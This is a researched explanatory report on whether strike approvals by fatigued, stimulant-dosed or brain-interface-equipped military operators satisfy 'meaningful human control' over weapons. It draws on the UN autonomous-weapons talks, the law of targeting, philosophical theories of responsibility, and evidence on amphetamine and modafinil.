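# Whether decisions by drugged or neurally augmented military operators count as meaningful human control

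## What are meaningful human control and operator augmentation?

Meaningful human control is a standard that many governments and campaigners want to apply to weapons. It means that humans have enough influence over the use of force to make lawful judgments, and for someone to be held responsible afterwards. Governments have not agreed on a definition. Operator augmentation is the use of drugs, brain stimulation or neural interfaces to improve a weapon operator's performance or restore it after fatigue. The operator is the person who selects, approves or supervises an attack. People who argue about human control have usually not questioned the operator's mental state, but augmentation makes it harder to ignore.

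In a hypothetical strike decision, a surveillance drone has found a truck beside a farmhouse, software has marked the truck as a military vehicle, and an operator has about forty seconds to approve or refuse a strike. The log would record that a human approved the strike in each of three cases. In the first, the operator has slept well, studies the picture, sees no civilians and presses the button. In the second, the operator has been awake for thirty hours and took modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, earlier in the shift. In the third, the operator is rested but wears a headset that picks up electrical signals from the brain, and a computer treats an imagined button press as approval.

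People disagree about whether those approvals should count equally. On one view, modafinil restores some of the judgment a tired person has lost, and the headset is a new kind of trigger. On the other, a drug might change someone's confidence or appetite for risk without anyone noticing, and a weapon controlled through a decoder acts on a statistical guess about what the operator meant. The answer may differ for drugs and interfaces, because a drug affects the person making the judgment, while a headset affects how that judgment reaches the weapon. Philosophers have their own tests for when a decision belongs to the person who made it, but this section starts with the diplomatic and legal vocabulary because the phrase "meaningful human control" began there.

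### Where the phrase came from, and why states dispute the wording

The British advocacy group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. The UN talks on autonomous weapons stem from a mandate of the same year, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Article 36's early papers assumed that a machine applying force without human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, without a clear mind or any awareness of the situation, is not really in control. The second premise concerns the operator's mental state as well as the machine, which makes the phrase relevant to drugs and neural augmentation.

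The drafts negotiated in Geneva have used other terms. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has led this work since 2017, lately through a "rolling text" that the chair revises between sessions. In 2024 the drafts referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", and later to "human control and judgement". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, uses "human judgement and control". Campaigners have not strongly contested the choice of term. Article 36 (2024) treated the draft's wording as equivalent to its own, and Human Rights Watch (2025) called it a related concept. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treated the content of the standard as more important than the term. Stop Killer Robots (2026), however, worried that talks focused on legal compliance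 would play down the broader importance of human control, which the coalition regards as an ethical matter too.

States disagree over the wording. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the session of 31 August to 4 September 2026, shows delegates spending much of the debate on the chair's proposal to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change. Its delegate argued that "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggests someone must control the weapon continuously, whereas people can also exercise judgment in the design, the mission plan and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom regarded human mechanisms of control as one facet of a wider set, and human judgment as the critical part. Norway was very sceptical of the change, arguing that people must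 be able to apply the outcome of their judgments to the weapon. Pakistan's delegate thought the bare word "control" would lead readers to imagine a machine controlling itself.

Pakistan also distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The delegate meant the capacity to constrain a weapon, but the distinction also applies to the operator. An exhausted or badly medicated operator may take every care and still lack the capacity.

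The United States uses a different formula. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment hours before a weapon fires, and US officials have maintained that it does not require manual control of the weapon. "Appropriate" sets no fixed minimum, since the level varies with the weapon and the situation. The US formula may be closer to meaningful human control than its wording suggests. By Pakistan's account of the September session, the US delegation proposed that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including steps they take before using the weapon.

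Another set of terms describes the person's place in the process. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after someone has approved that attack. With a human *on the loop*, it selects and attacks targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the weapon or can step in once it is running. All the operators in the truck example are in the loop. These terms don't indicate whether the person is alert, well informed or able to think in the time available. In September, Singapore's delegate described a hypothetical air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, and said a human would probably lack the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully in that time. Singapore offered this as a reason not to demand constant human control, but it could as easily be a reason to help the human think faster.

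### What an attacker has to judge

Most delegations tie human control to three rules on attacks, which states codified in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only military objectives and fighters, not civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* prohibits them from launching an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precautions* requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

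Identifying a target is partly a matter of recognition, which a sensor may do well. A tank is a military objective by its nature. Other objects become targets only through their use, location or purpose, which can change before their label is updated. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and then returned to civilian use before the strike. Whoever attacks the bus has to know whether it is in military or civilian use at that moment.

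Proportionality is harder still to judge, because there is no unit for measuring what is "excessive". Someone has to weigh expected deaths against a military gain, and both are forecasts. The United Kingdom made this point about Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, under which people must judge expected effects and anticipated advantage. Norway added that the article's duty of constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change, so a decision made before activation will not always be enough. The ICRC told the session that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly.

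These rules make the question about the truck more precise. Fatigue threatens verification because a tired operator may miss the child at the edge of the picture. A drug that altered someone's tolerance for risk could change what they judge to be "excessive". An interface that shortened the time between seeing and firing could leave the operator too little time to fulfill the duty to cancel. Experiments would have to establish whether real drugs and devices have these effects.

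### Drugs, stimulation and interfaces

In *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*, Casey, Pattyn and colleagues (2025) divide military augmentation into two kinds. "Optimisation" improves performance up to the limit of innate human potential, which includes repairing a decline during a task. "Enhancement" takes performance beyond that limit or adds a capability people do not have. Modafinil for a sleepless operator is optimisation, and a device that feeds data into the brain would be enhancement. The distinction helps in judging control because one can compare a restored operator with the same person when rested, but there is no such baseline for an operator with a new capability.

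Brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which record brain signals and turn them into data or commands, need finer sorting than drugs do.

| Kind | What it does | State in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | Keep a tired operator awake and alert | In service |
| Brain stimulation | Changes neural activity with electric current, magnetic fields, light or ultrasound | In testing |
| Active BCI | Acts on a command the user forms deliberately, such as an imagined button press | In testing for steering machines; hypothetical for firing weapons |
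| Reactive BCI | Acts on the brain's automatic response to a stimulus, possibly before the user is aware of it | Experimental; hypothetical for firing weapons |
| Passive BCI | Monitors states such as fatigue or workload and takes no commands | In testing |
| Bidirectional BCI | Reads from the brain and also sends signals to it | Medical research; hypothetical for enhancing healthy operators |
| Closed-loop device | Measures the user's state and adjusts its own stimulation, filtering or prompts | Some medical use; hypothetical in weapon control |

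Only the stimulants have been used in military service. Air forces have issued "go pills", usually dextroamphetamine, to keep aircrew awake on long missions. Casey and colleagues list prolonged military operations among the uses of modafinil, which is not an amphetamine, and give the usual dose as 100 to 200 milligrams twice in 24 hours. French military researchers developed a possible successor that combines modafinil with the heart drug flecainide. It preserved cognition better through 40 hours without sleep, but the company that bought the patent never began production. Because people respond differently to such drugs, Casey and colleagues recommend testing each person's tolerance before any operational use, arguing that no army sends people into combat with weapons they have never handled.

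Brain stimulation is at an earlier stage. The same review describes non-invasive methods as promising, with apparently minimal side effects, but gives two reasons for caution: stimulation may improve one mental function while weakening another that the mission needs, and an early gain in attention may be followed by a decline. These risks bear on human control because an operator could do better on a vigilance test but worse at weighing civilian harm. In April 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA introduced a programme called RESTORE. *Assessing the State of the Weaponization and Militarisation of Neurotechnologies* (Gill and Drozynski, 2025) describes it as an effort to maintain the cognitive performance of soldiers restricted to three hours' sleep, partly through non-invasive stimulation.

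Anna Gielas, a researcher affiliated with the University of Cambridge, wrote on an ICRC blog in August 2025 that countries such as the United States and China are field-testing BCIs. Gill and Drozynski call military neurotechnology "still under development", which is compatible with her account because equipment is field-tested well before it is issued to units. *Augmentation Nation* (Davis, Dajee and Bhayana, 2025) adds that Chinese military institutes are reportedly pursuing BCIs and the monitoring of soldiers' brain activity, and that Russia reportedly has a BCI chip project. The brief argues for greater US investment, and its account of rival programmes relies mostly on reports and official statements, so it is better evidence of intent than of fielded equipment.

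In *Merging Man and Machine* (2025), Denise Koecke imagines a soldier using an active BCI to fire a machine gun on an unmanned ground vehicle. The soldier watches the vehicle's camera feed, identifies a target and imagines pushing a button with the right hand. The computer recognises the signal and authorises the gun to fire. In her reactive version, the device captures the brain's response when the soldier spots the target, so the gun fires before any conscious decision. Both are thought experiments, but Gielas describes actual experiments in which researchers used the brain's automatic response to a mistake to correct the behaviour of robots and AI systems. She also points out that even with an active BCI, a decoder has to interpret sometimes ambiguous brain activity, and after a wrongful killing investigators may struggle to tell intention from malfunction or a flaw in the decoding.

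Passive BCIs could also support human control. Gielas suggests that a monitor might detect mental overload in one soldier and pass the decision to a less stressed colleague, or record a soldier's mental state for a later inquiry. She also warns about the intrusion into soldiers' private mental lives. If the decision were passed on automatically, the monitor would become part of a closed loop in which software determines which human decides.

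Militaries have wanted bidirectional devices for some time. Afina's *Human Control Is Essential to the Responsible Use of Military Neurotechnology* (2019) described a 2018 DARPA call for non-surgical interfaces that would carry information both ways between soldiers and autonomous systems. Seven years later, Gielas's working example was still medical, a prosthetic arm that returns a sense of grip to its wearer. She described enhancing healthy people as a theoretical possibility.

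### The state of the talks, and what the drafts contain on the operator

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced a consensus of 128 states. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), called the result a significant diplomatic breakthrough that leaves key questions open. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not fully reflect states' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

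Those negotiations did not follow. The CCW's review conference in November ran past its deadline, with Russia among the states holding back and negotiators weighing a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that at about two in the morning on the final night, the text still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. On 21 November, states agreed to elaborate an instrument by consensus, with its legal status unsettled. One can fairly describe this outcome as a decision to start developing rules or as a failure to start negotiating a treaty. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026)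 in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

Outside the Geneva talks, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding between the United States and China does not cover conventional strikes such as the one on the truck, and it sets no standard for the condition of the human in control.

The Geneva drafts place more requirements on the machine than on the person. Under the rolling text of December 2025, states should train operators, give them guidance and understandable interfaces, ensure they understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's suggestion. The text has no provision on an operator's fatigue, medication or neural equipment. The July 2026 draft appears to keep the same emphasis. In its August paper, the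 ICRC listed the provisions it considered essential and those it wanted added. The lists include predictability, testing, types of target and human judgement, but not the operator's fitness. A state could still argue that "context-appropriate" covers fitness, because the operator's condition is part of the context. In 2019, Afina had asked whether discussions of military neurotechnology could join this process, and had called for users to have an unconditional power to override such devices.

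The wording of the September report may make the question unavoidable anyway. Under paragraph 25, as Sari quotes it, a weapon and the technology working with it count as a lethal autonomous weapon system if together they can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari worries that the looser language on components could cover sensors and analytical software that only supply data to a weapon. A headset that does the same might also qualify. A gun that fires on an operator's automatic brain response falls outside the definition if that response counts as "intervention", but if it does not, the gun may count as autonomous even with a soldier connected to it.

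## What makes a decision the operator's own?

Whether an automatic brain response counts as human intervention depends on what makes an act a person's own. Philosophers have long debated that question, mostly in work on free will. Liu and Xu (2025) explain in *Human-controllable AI* that a theory from this debate now underpins the main philosophical account of meaningful human control. The theory suits the case of augmented operators well because its standard examples of people who lack control include those under the influence of potent drugs through no fault of their own and those whose brains someone else is manipulating.

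### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe the kind of control that they argue makes someone morally responsible for an action, even if prior causes determine everything people do. They call it "guidance control". A person has it when the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer explains that "mechanism" just means the way an action comes about, such as ordinary practical reasoning or direct electronic stimulation of the brain.

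The test for responsiveness keeps the mechanism fixed, changes the reasons and considers what the person would do. Suppose an operator studies the picture and approves a strike on a truck beside a farmhouse. If a child had been standing there, would the same operator, thinking in the same way, have noticed and refused? Fischer separates the noticing ("reasons-recognition") from the refusing ("reasons-reactivity"). He requires that the person be able to recognize a suitable range of reasons, including moral ones, but requires much less reliability in acting on them.

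That leniency has an awkward result in a case imagined by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred's agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years, although he would leave if the house were on fire. On the original theory, Fred is responsible for staying in because some reason would get him out. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) was open to a stricter version in which responding only to extreme reasons might not be enough, but he did not say how much responsiveness would be. That threshold matters in targeting. An operator who would hold fire for a full school bus, but not for one child half hidden by a wall, responds to some reasons and is still a poor safeguard.

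People make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it, usually as they grow up. Based on evidence, they come to see that their choices affect the world and accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Mele's counterexample is Phil, an otherwise normal adult who has become convinced that nobody deserves praise or blame. On this account, Phil would escape responsibility for everything he does. Fischer was willing to drop the requirement to accept blame. For military purposes that seems wise, since otherwise an operator could avoid responsibility by sincerely believing that the software makes the decisions.

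Guidance control does not require the ability to do otherwise. Fischer describes a driver who steers right without knowing that a fault would have sent the car right whatever the driver did. In Harry Frankfurt's better-known cases, someone stands ready to interfere with a person's brain if that person shows any inclination to choose differently, but never has to act. Fischer concludes that people in such cases can be responsible, because they acted on their own reasoning. If he is right, an operator whose abort button is broken can still be responsible for approving a strike.

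### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended guidance control from a single mind to a system of people and machines. They treat the weapon, its software and its interface as parts of the mechanism through which people act. They turn reasons-responsiveness into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

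A system satisfies *tracking* if its behavior responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of children at a target. The method of observation must lead to the belief that children are there when they are there, and only then. The system must then act as the humans' reasons require. A run of correct answers does not prove tracking. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

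*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be at the controls. A drunk driver may be incapable of control at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead. With go pills, it can trace back to both the pilot, who knowingly takes the pill, and the air force, which supplies it and schedules the mission that makes it necessary.

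Tracing requires the same person to have the relevant understanding and accept responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies tracing. Drugs could produce the same gap if a flight surgeon knew the side effects but considered targeting the crew's responsibility, while the crew accepted that responsibility but knew little about the side effects.

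An attack can meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and still be unlawful. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon can satisfy both, and is culpable for that reason.

### Kwik's legal model

Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, approached the question through the law and practice of targeting. He reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021, found five recurring elements, and arranged them in the order a commander would meet them. The central figure is the "deployer", who decides to use the weapon.

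The deployer starts with *awareness* of how the weapon works, what is happening in the target area and how the weapon will behave there. The deployer then decides whether to use the weapon (*weaponeering*) and how to restrict its use (*context control*), for example by limiting the targets, area or time, or by keeping a supervisor on a live link. Awareness informs both choices, which should make the attack's effects *predictable*. The deployer is then *accountable* for the outcome, having known enough to foresee it and made the choices that caused it.

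Strength in one element can make up for weakness in another. Kwik cites the argument that a commander who struggles to understand a weapon should restrict it more tightly. The same could apply to people. A squadron commander who knows that a crew has been awake for thirty hours could confine it to fixed targets far from civilians, allow more time for each decision, or cancel the mission.

Kwik's model is practical, but it takes the deployer's point of view, from which the operator's fatigue or medication is one more fact about the system. A commander could therefore satisfy the model while the person who approves the strike has very little control. In the extreme case, the weapon would fire before the operator is aware of the target.

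### Four questions about an operator

These theories suggest four questions to ask about any augmented operator.

Guidance control and tracking both test for responsiveness to reasons. Applied to the operator, the test is whether they can see that a child is present, recognize this as a reason not to fire, and hold fire.

*Does the operator understand what the augmentation does to them?* Kwik requires the person deploying a weapon to know its limits, and an operator needs similar knowledge of their own altered state. It may be enough to know that a pill can make people overconfident, because an operator who knows this can recheck their judgment. They don't need to know any pharmacology.

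*Does the operator endorse the drug's or device's influence?* Endorsement means accepting the decision, or the process behind it, as one's own. In an army, a signed consent form is weak evidence of this. In *Developing the Super Soldier*, Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal (2018) summarize two of their contributors' arguments about consent. C. Anthony Pfaff sees a deep problem with consent in an organization that assumes soldiers have limited autonomy. James Ness and Steve Kornguth argue that soldiers cannot give informed consent to enhancements whose long-term consequences are unclear.

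*Can the operator refuse or veto?* An operator might be able to refuse the augmentation beforehand, or veto the strike once it is under way. An operator may have one of these options without the other. For example, a pilot who was ordered to take a pill may still be free to hold fire.

The case for a veto comes more from law than from the theory of responsibility. Someone has to be able to carry out the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack. Kwik found that writers disagree sharply over whether this duty requires a live link to a human, although they broadly accept the other elements.

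In their work on omissions, Fischer and Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped any rescue. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that he is not responsible for failing to save the child, because he had no control over whether the child was saved, although one could still condemn his decision not to try. Similarly, an operator who chooses not to abort a strike, unaware that the abort button is broken, may be responsible for approving the strike but is not responsible for failing to stop it.

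In a variant, a second man keeps the sharks penned and would release them only if the bystander jumped in. Fischer and Ravizza think the bystander is now responsible for the child not being saved, but the philosopher Carl Ginet disagrees. A neural device that suppressed a veto only when the operator began to form one would raise the same dispute.

### One strike, four operators

Suppose that twenty seconds into the forty-second window, someone walks out of the farmhouse toward the truck carrying something long and thin. The object is a rifle, the person is a fighter, and the truck is full of ammunition. Four operators see this on four otherwise identical nights. Each approves the strike, and each strike is lawful. The logs are identical, but the operators differ in what they would have done if the figure had been a child with a hoe.

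The first operator has been awake for thirty hours and has taken nothing. The second has been awake just as long but has drunk coffee, which restores enough attention for the task. The third has taken amphetamine and is wide awake. Suppose the drug also makes this operator surer of first impressions, though whether amphetamine does this is a question for experiments. The fourth wears a headset that supposedly only monitors fatigue, but nobody has told the operator that it also delivers a weak current that sharpens attention.

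| Operator | Responds to reasons? | Understands the influence? | Endorses it? | Can refuse or veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhausted | Doubtful: might miss the child | Partly: feels tired, may not know how impaired | Nothing added to endorse | Can veto the strike, but not refuse the shift |
| On caffeine | Yes | Yes, from long experience | Yes | Can do both |
| On amphetamine | Partly: sees the figure, may take the hoe for a rifle | Knows about wakefulness, not about confidence | Yes, perhaps under pressure | Can veto the strike; may pay a price for refusing the pill |
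| Under unnoticed stimulation | Yes: sees the child and refuses | No | No | Can veto the strike, but not refuse the current |

The operator on caffeine passes every test, so being on a drug cannot by itself disqualify someone. The exhausted operator's approval is their own because nobody has interfered with their mind, but it offers the child little protection. If the operator chose to stay up all night before a planned shift, responsibility traces back to that choice. If a commander ordered thirty hours on duty, much of the responsibility lies with the commander.

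Whether a decision made on amphetamine is the operator's own depends on how much responsiveness to reasons is enough. The operator notices more than the exhausted colleague does and would refuse in many situations, but might fail to do so in the one that matters here. Knowing that the drug inflates confidence could change the answer, because the operator can then zoom in before deciding. Understanding the drug's effects may therefore improve responsiveness as well as make blame fairer.

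The tests give the most conflicting results for the operator under stimulation, who protects the child better than the exhausted operator would. The whole system could satisfy tracking. It could also satisfy tracing if the medical officer who set the current understands its effects and accepts responsibility for them, and a fully informed commander could satisfy Kwik's model. However, the operator does not own the process behind the decision. The attack could therefore be under meaningful human control even though the operator who approved it did not control it.

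From the child's point of view, responsiveness matters most, and endorsement can't replace it. Ownership matters more when investigators decide whom to blame, and also to the operator. Wolfendale (2008), in *Performance-Enhancing Technologies and Moral Responsibility in the Military*, argues that armed forces can't keep their own ethical commitments without morally responsible personnel. Responsibility also makes integrity, guilt and remorse possible, which Wolfendale considers important for moral growth and psychological well-being. An enhancement that undermined responsibility would wrong the operator even if every strike were lawful.

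### Manipulation

The operator under stimulation resembles a common example in the free-will literature. Fischer accepts that someone under secret brain stimulation, hypnosis or brainwashing could still respond to reasons in the right way. But he denies that such a person is responsible, because their practical reasoning is not their own, and cites *The Manchurian Candidate*, a story of secret mind control, as an example. This is why guidance control requires ownership as well as responsiveness to reasons.

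Skeptics about free will use manipulation to attack the whole theory. Derk Pereboom describes four cases. Neuroscientists directly control the first man's reasoning, and they programmed the second man at the start of his life. The third man's community trained him rigorously, and the fourth case is an ordinary person in a world where prior causes determine everything. If the first man is not responsible, and no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference, then the ordinary person is not responsible either. Fischer replies that an action's history matters. In his view, causes that merely determine someone's reasoning do not take it over, and ordinary people have taken responsibility for the way they reason.

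Armies don't need to settle the wider dispute about free will, but the steps in Pereboom's argument are uncomfortable for them because military training also shapes people's reactions on purpose. A theory that ruled out all deliberate shaping would rule out drill. Secrecy, and whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning, seem more promising criteria. Recruits generally know that they are being drilled and roughly why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion and indoctrination, which can all be done without drugs or electrodes, stop a decision from being the person's own.

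On this view, full enough disclosure could make the headset a tool rather than a means of manipulation. Taking responsibility requires beliefs based on evidence, and an operator who is told only that a device "supports focus", when it also dulls distress, has not received the relevant evidence.

A harder problem is whether people who took responsibility for their ordinary thinking also own their thinking on amphetamine. That depends on whether the same mechanism produces both, and Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases to decide. Coffee and secret electrodes are fairly clear cases, but strong stimulants are not. Ginet suggested dropping talk of mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as they actually were at the time, would have responded to reasons. This test is attractive for drugs because researchers can give people the drug and see how they respond. Fischer was open to the idea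 but suspected that defining "the agent as he actually was" would raise the same puzzle.

Familiarity with the drug may help in practice. A pilot who has taken the pill in training and seen how their judgment changed has evidence to draw on when taking responsibility for using it. This is another reason for the tolerance tests that Casey and colleagues recommend.

### Whose reasons count?

Critics can object that tracking is incomplete because it does not specify whose reasons the system must follow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede this. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, so a system could track those of a designer or legislator and ignore the operator's. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, likewise ask how to define the relevant human in given circumstances. The gap is serious for augmented operators because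 a headset that steered their attention toward whatever its manufacturer or the high command considered important would still track human reasons.

One reply sorts reasons by how close they are to the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. *Proximal* reasons are close to the action, like a driver's reason to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader plans, values and norms, like the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car can respond to every proximal reason on the road and still fail to serve the driver's plan. A stimulated operator could fail in the same way, reacting faster to every movement near the truck but no longer acting on the commitment to spare civilians.

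This helps to describe the failure but does not establish who has authority when reasons conflict. For weapons, the law provides part of the answer. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are distal reasons that bind the operator, the commander and the state, so a system that tracked a commander's wish to ignore them would be under someone's control but still unlawful. Within those rules, people can disagree about what counts as excessive harm, and the theory does not determine whose judgment prevails. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the system. An operator whose attention someone else is steering should therefore bear less responsibility, and whoever sets the device should bear more.

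### The ordinary soldier under fire

Another objection is that the standard is too high for anyone. Soldiers in combat are often frightened, tired and short of information, and may lack the "cognitive clarity or awareness" that Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, require of someone who presses a fire button. If soldiers fail this standard while sober and unaugmented, it seems arbitrary to discount an operator's decision because of amphetamine or a neural headset.

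None of these theories requires perfect judgment. Fischer and Ravizza require only moderate responsiveness, which concerns what a person is generally able to recognize and do, and people can have an ability without using it successfully every time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a reasonable threshold that varies with the purpose. Kwik judges a deployer's precautions by what one would expect of a reasonable officer in the same position. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass argue that control is a matter of degree and varies with the context and the competence of the people and machines involved.

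Because control comes in degrees, we can compare an augmented operator with the same person unaugmented, in the same conditions. Sometimes the augmented operator will have more control. *Sola dosis facit venenum*, an article on the ethics of altering soldiers, defends optimization as necessary for lawful and morally justifiable decisions in battle. If coffee restores an exhausted operator's ability to notice a child, it would be unreasonable to say that the coffee reduced human control.

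The comparison can also set too low a standard. Almost any stimulant might look beneficial when the alternative is an operator who has gone thirty hours without sleep, and a commander who causes the exhaustion should not get credit for treating it. A rested operator is the fairer baseline when the military could have provided one. If an emergency made that impossible, the exhausted operator is the realistic baseline, but the commander can still narrow the mission to one the available operator is able to judge. In the truck example, that might mean waiting until the figure with the long, thin object is close enough to identify.

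## How do amphetamine and modafinil change judgment?

Judging a strike requires several abilities besides staying awake. An operator watching the truck beside the farmhouse has to notice the figure next to it, identify what the figure is carrying, resist a hasty response and know how far to trust the identification. A drug could improve one of these abilities and leave another unchanged or worse. In experiments, amphetamine and modafinil have both restored alertness after long periods without sleep. The results for planning, risk and confidence are more mixed, and differ between the two drugs in ways that matter for human control.

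### What the experiments measure

Researchers measure *wakefulness* by asking people how sleepy they feel and testing their vigilance. In one version of the vigilance test, used in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025), a signal appears every two to ten seconds for ten minutes, and the person presses the space bar on seeing it. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. *Accuracy* is the share of correct answers on a task with right and wrong answers, such as mental addition.

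The Balloon Analog Risk Task is a common test of *risk-taking*. Each pump of a virtual balloon adds to a person's winnings, but they lose those winnings if the balloon bursts. The Iowa Gambling Task tests whether people learn which risks are bad. They draw cards from several decks, some of which offer tempting wins but lose money over time. The 26 volunteers in *Caffeine effects on risky decision making after 75 hours of sleep deprivation* readily learned to avoid the bad decks when they were rested.

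*Impulse control* is the ability to stop a response that is already under way. In a stop-signal task, people respond quickly to one cue but must stop themselves if a second cue follows. Impulse control differs from risk-taking, since someone can choose a large risk after long thought.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose an operator classifies 100 images and is 80% sure of each answer. The operator is well calibrated if 80 answers are right, but overconfident by 15 percentage points if only 65 are. A drug can improve accuracy while worsening calibration. If it raised the number of right answers from 65 to 75 but raised average confidence from 65% to 90%, the operator would make fewer mistakes but be less likely to suspect the ones that remained.

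Some researchers ask people to rate their confidence after every answer, while others ask them to rate their performance on a whole task. Researchers may also check whether the ratings rise and fall with performance, because someone who always rates themselves ten points too high can still notice when they are getting worse.

### How the two drugs act

Both drugs increase the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and attention, and affect norepinephrine, which is involved in arousal. Nerve cells normally reabsorb dopamine after releasing it. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) explains that dextroamphetamine blocks this reabsorption and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil also blocks reabsorption and changes the levels of other messengers. Researchers do not fully understand how it keeps people awake.

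According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, a review by Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues (2021), dextroamphetamine reaches its peak level in the blood after about an hour and a half, and modafinil after two to four hours. Both have long half-lives, about 10 hours for dextroamphetamine and 12 to 15 for modafinil. The review gives usual doses of 10 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, which aircrew can repeat every four hours, and 100 to 200 milligrams of modafinil, which they can repeat every four to five hours. Many experiments have used larger single doses, so they may exaggerate both the benefits and the side effects of the usual doses.

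### Alertness and accuracy

The case for the drugs is strongest when people have gone without sleep. In *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995), 41 military volunteers worked on mental tasks for 64 hours without sleep. Each took 300 milligrams of modafinil, 20 milligrams of dextroamphetamine or a placebo three times. People on either drug did better than those on placebo in tests of reaction time, logical reasoning and short-term memory. Modafinil caused fewer side effects than dextroamphetamine.

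A later experiment that also tested caffeine kept 48 young adults awake for 85 hours and gave each of them one dose after hour 64: 600 milligrams of caffeine, 20 of dextroamphetamine, 400 of modafinil, or a placebo. *Performance and alertness effects of caffeine, dextroamphetamine, and modafinil during sleep deprivation* (2005) reports that the three drugs restored simple reactions and alertness equally well for about two to four hours. The caffeine dose equaled roughly six cups of coffee, but the result still weakens the idea that prescription stimulants improve vigilance in ways that coffee cannot.

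J. A. and J. L. Caldwell, who spent years testing fatigue drugs on US military pilots, measured how well pilots flew, which is closer to the job. In one of their simulator experiments, pilots stayed awake for 37 hours and took 100 milligrams of modafinil after 17, 22 and 27 hours. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues report that the pilots' flying accuracy stayed within 15 to 30% of its rested level. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, describes ten pilots on the same dose over 37 hours who rated themselves more alert, vigorous and confident. The Caldwells also found that amphetamine improved flying in both simulators and real aircraft. These tests show that a drugged pilot can hold a course and an altitude, which is a different skill from identifying what is on the ground.

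In an earlier helicopter simulator study by the Caldwells, most of the pilots who took three 200-milligram doses of modafinil reported vertigo, nausea or dizziness.

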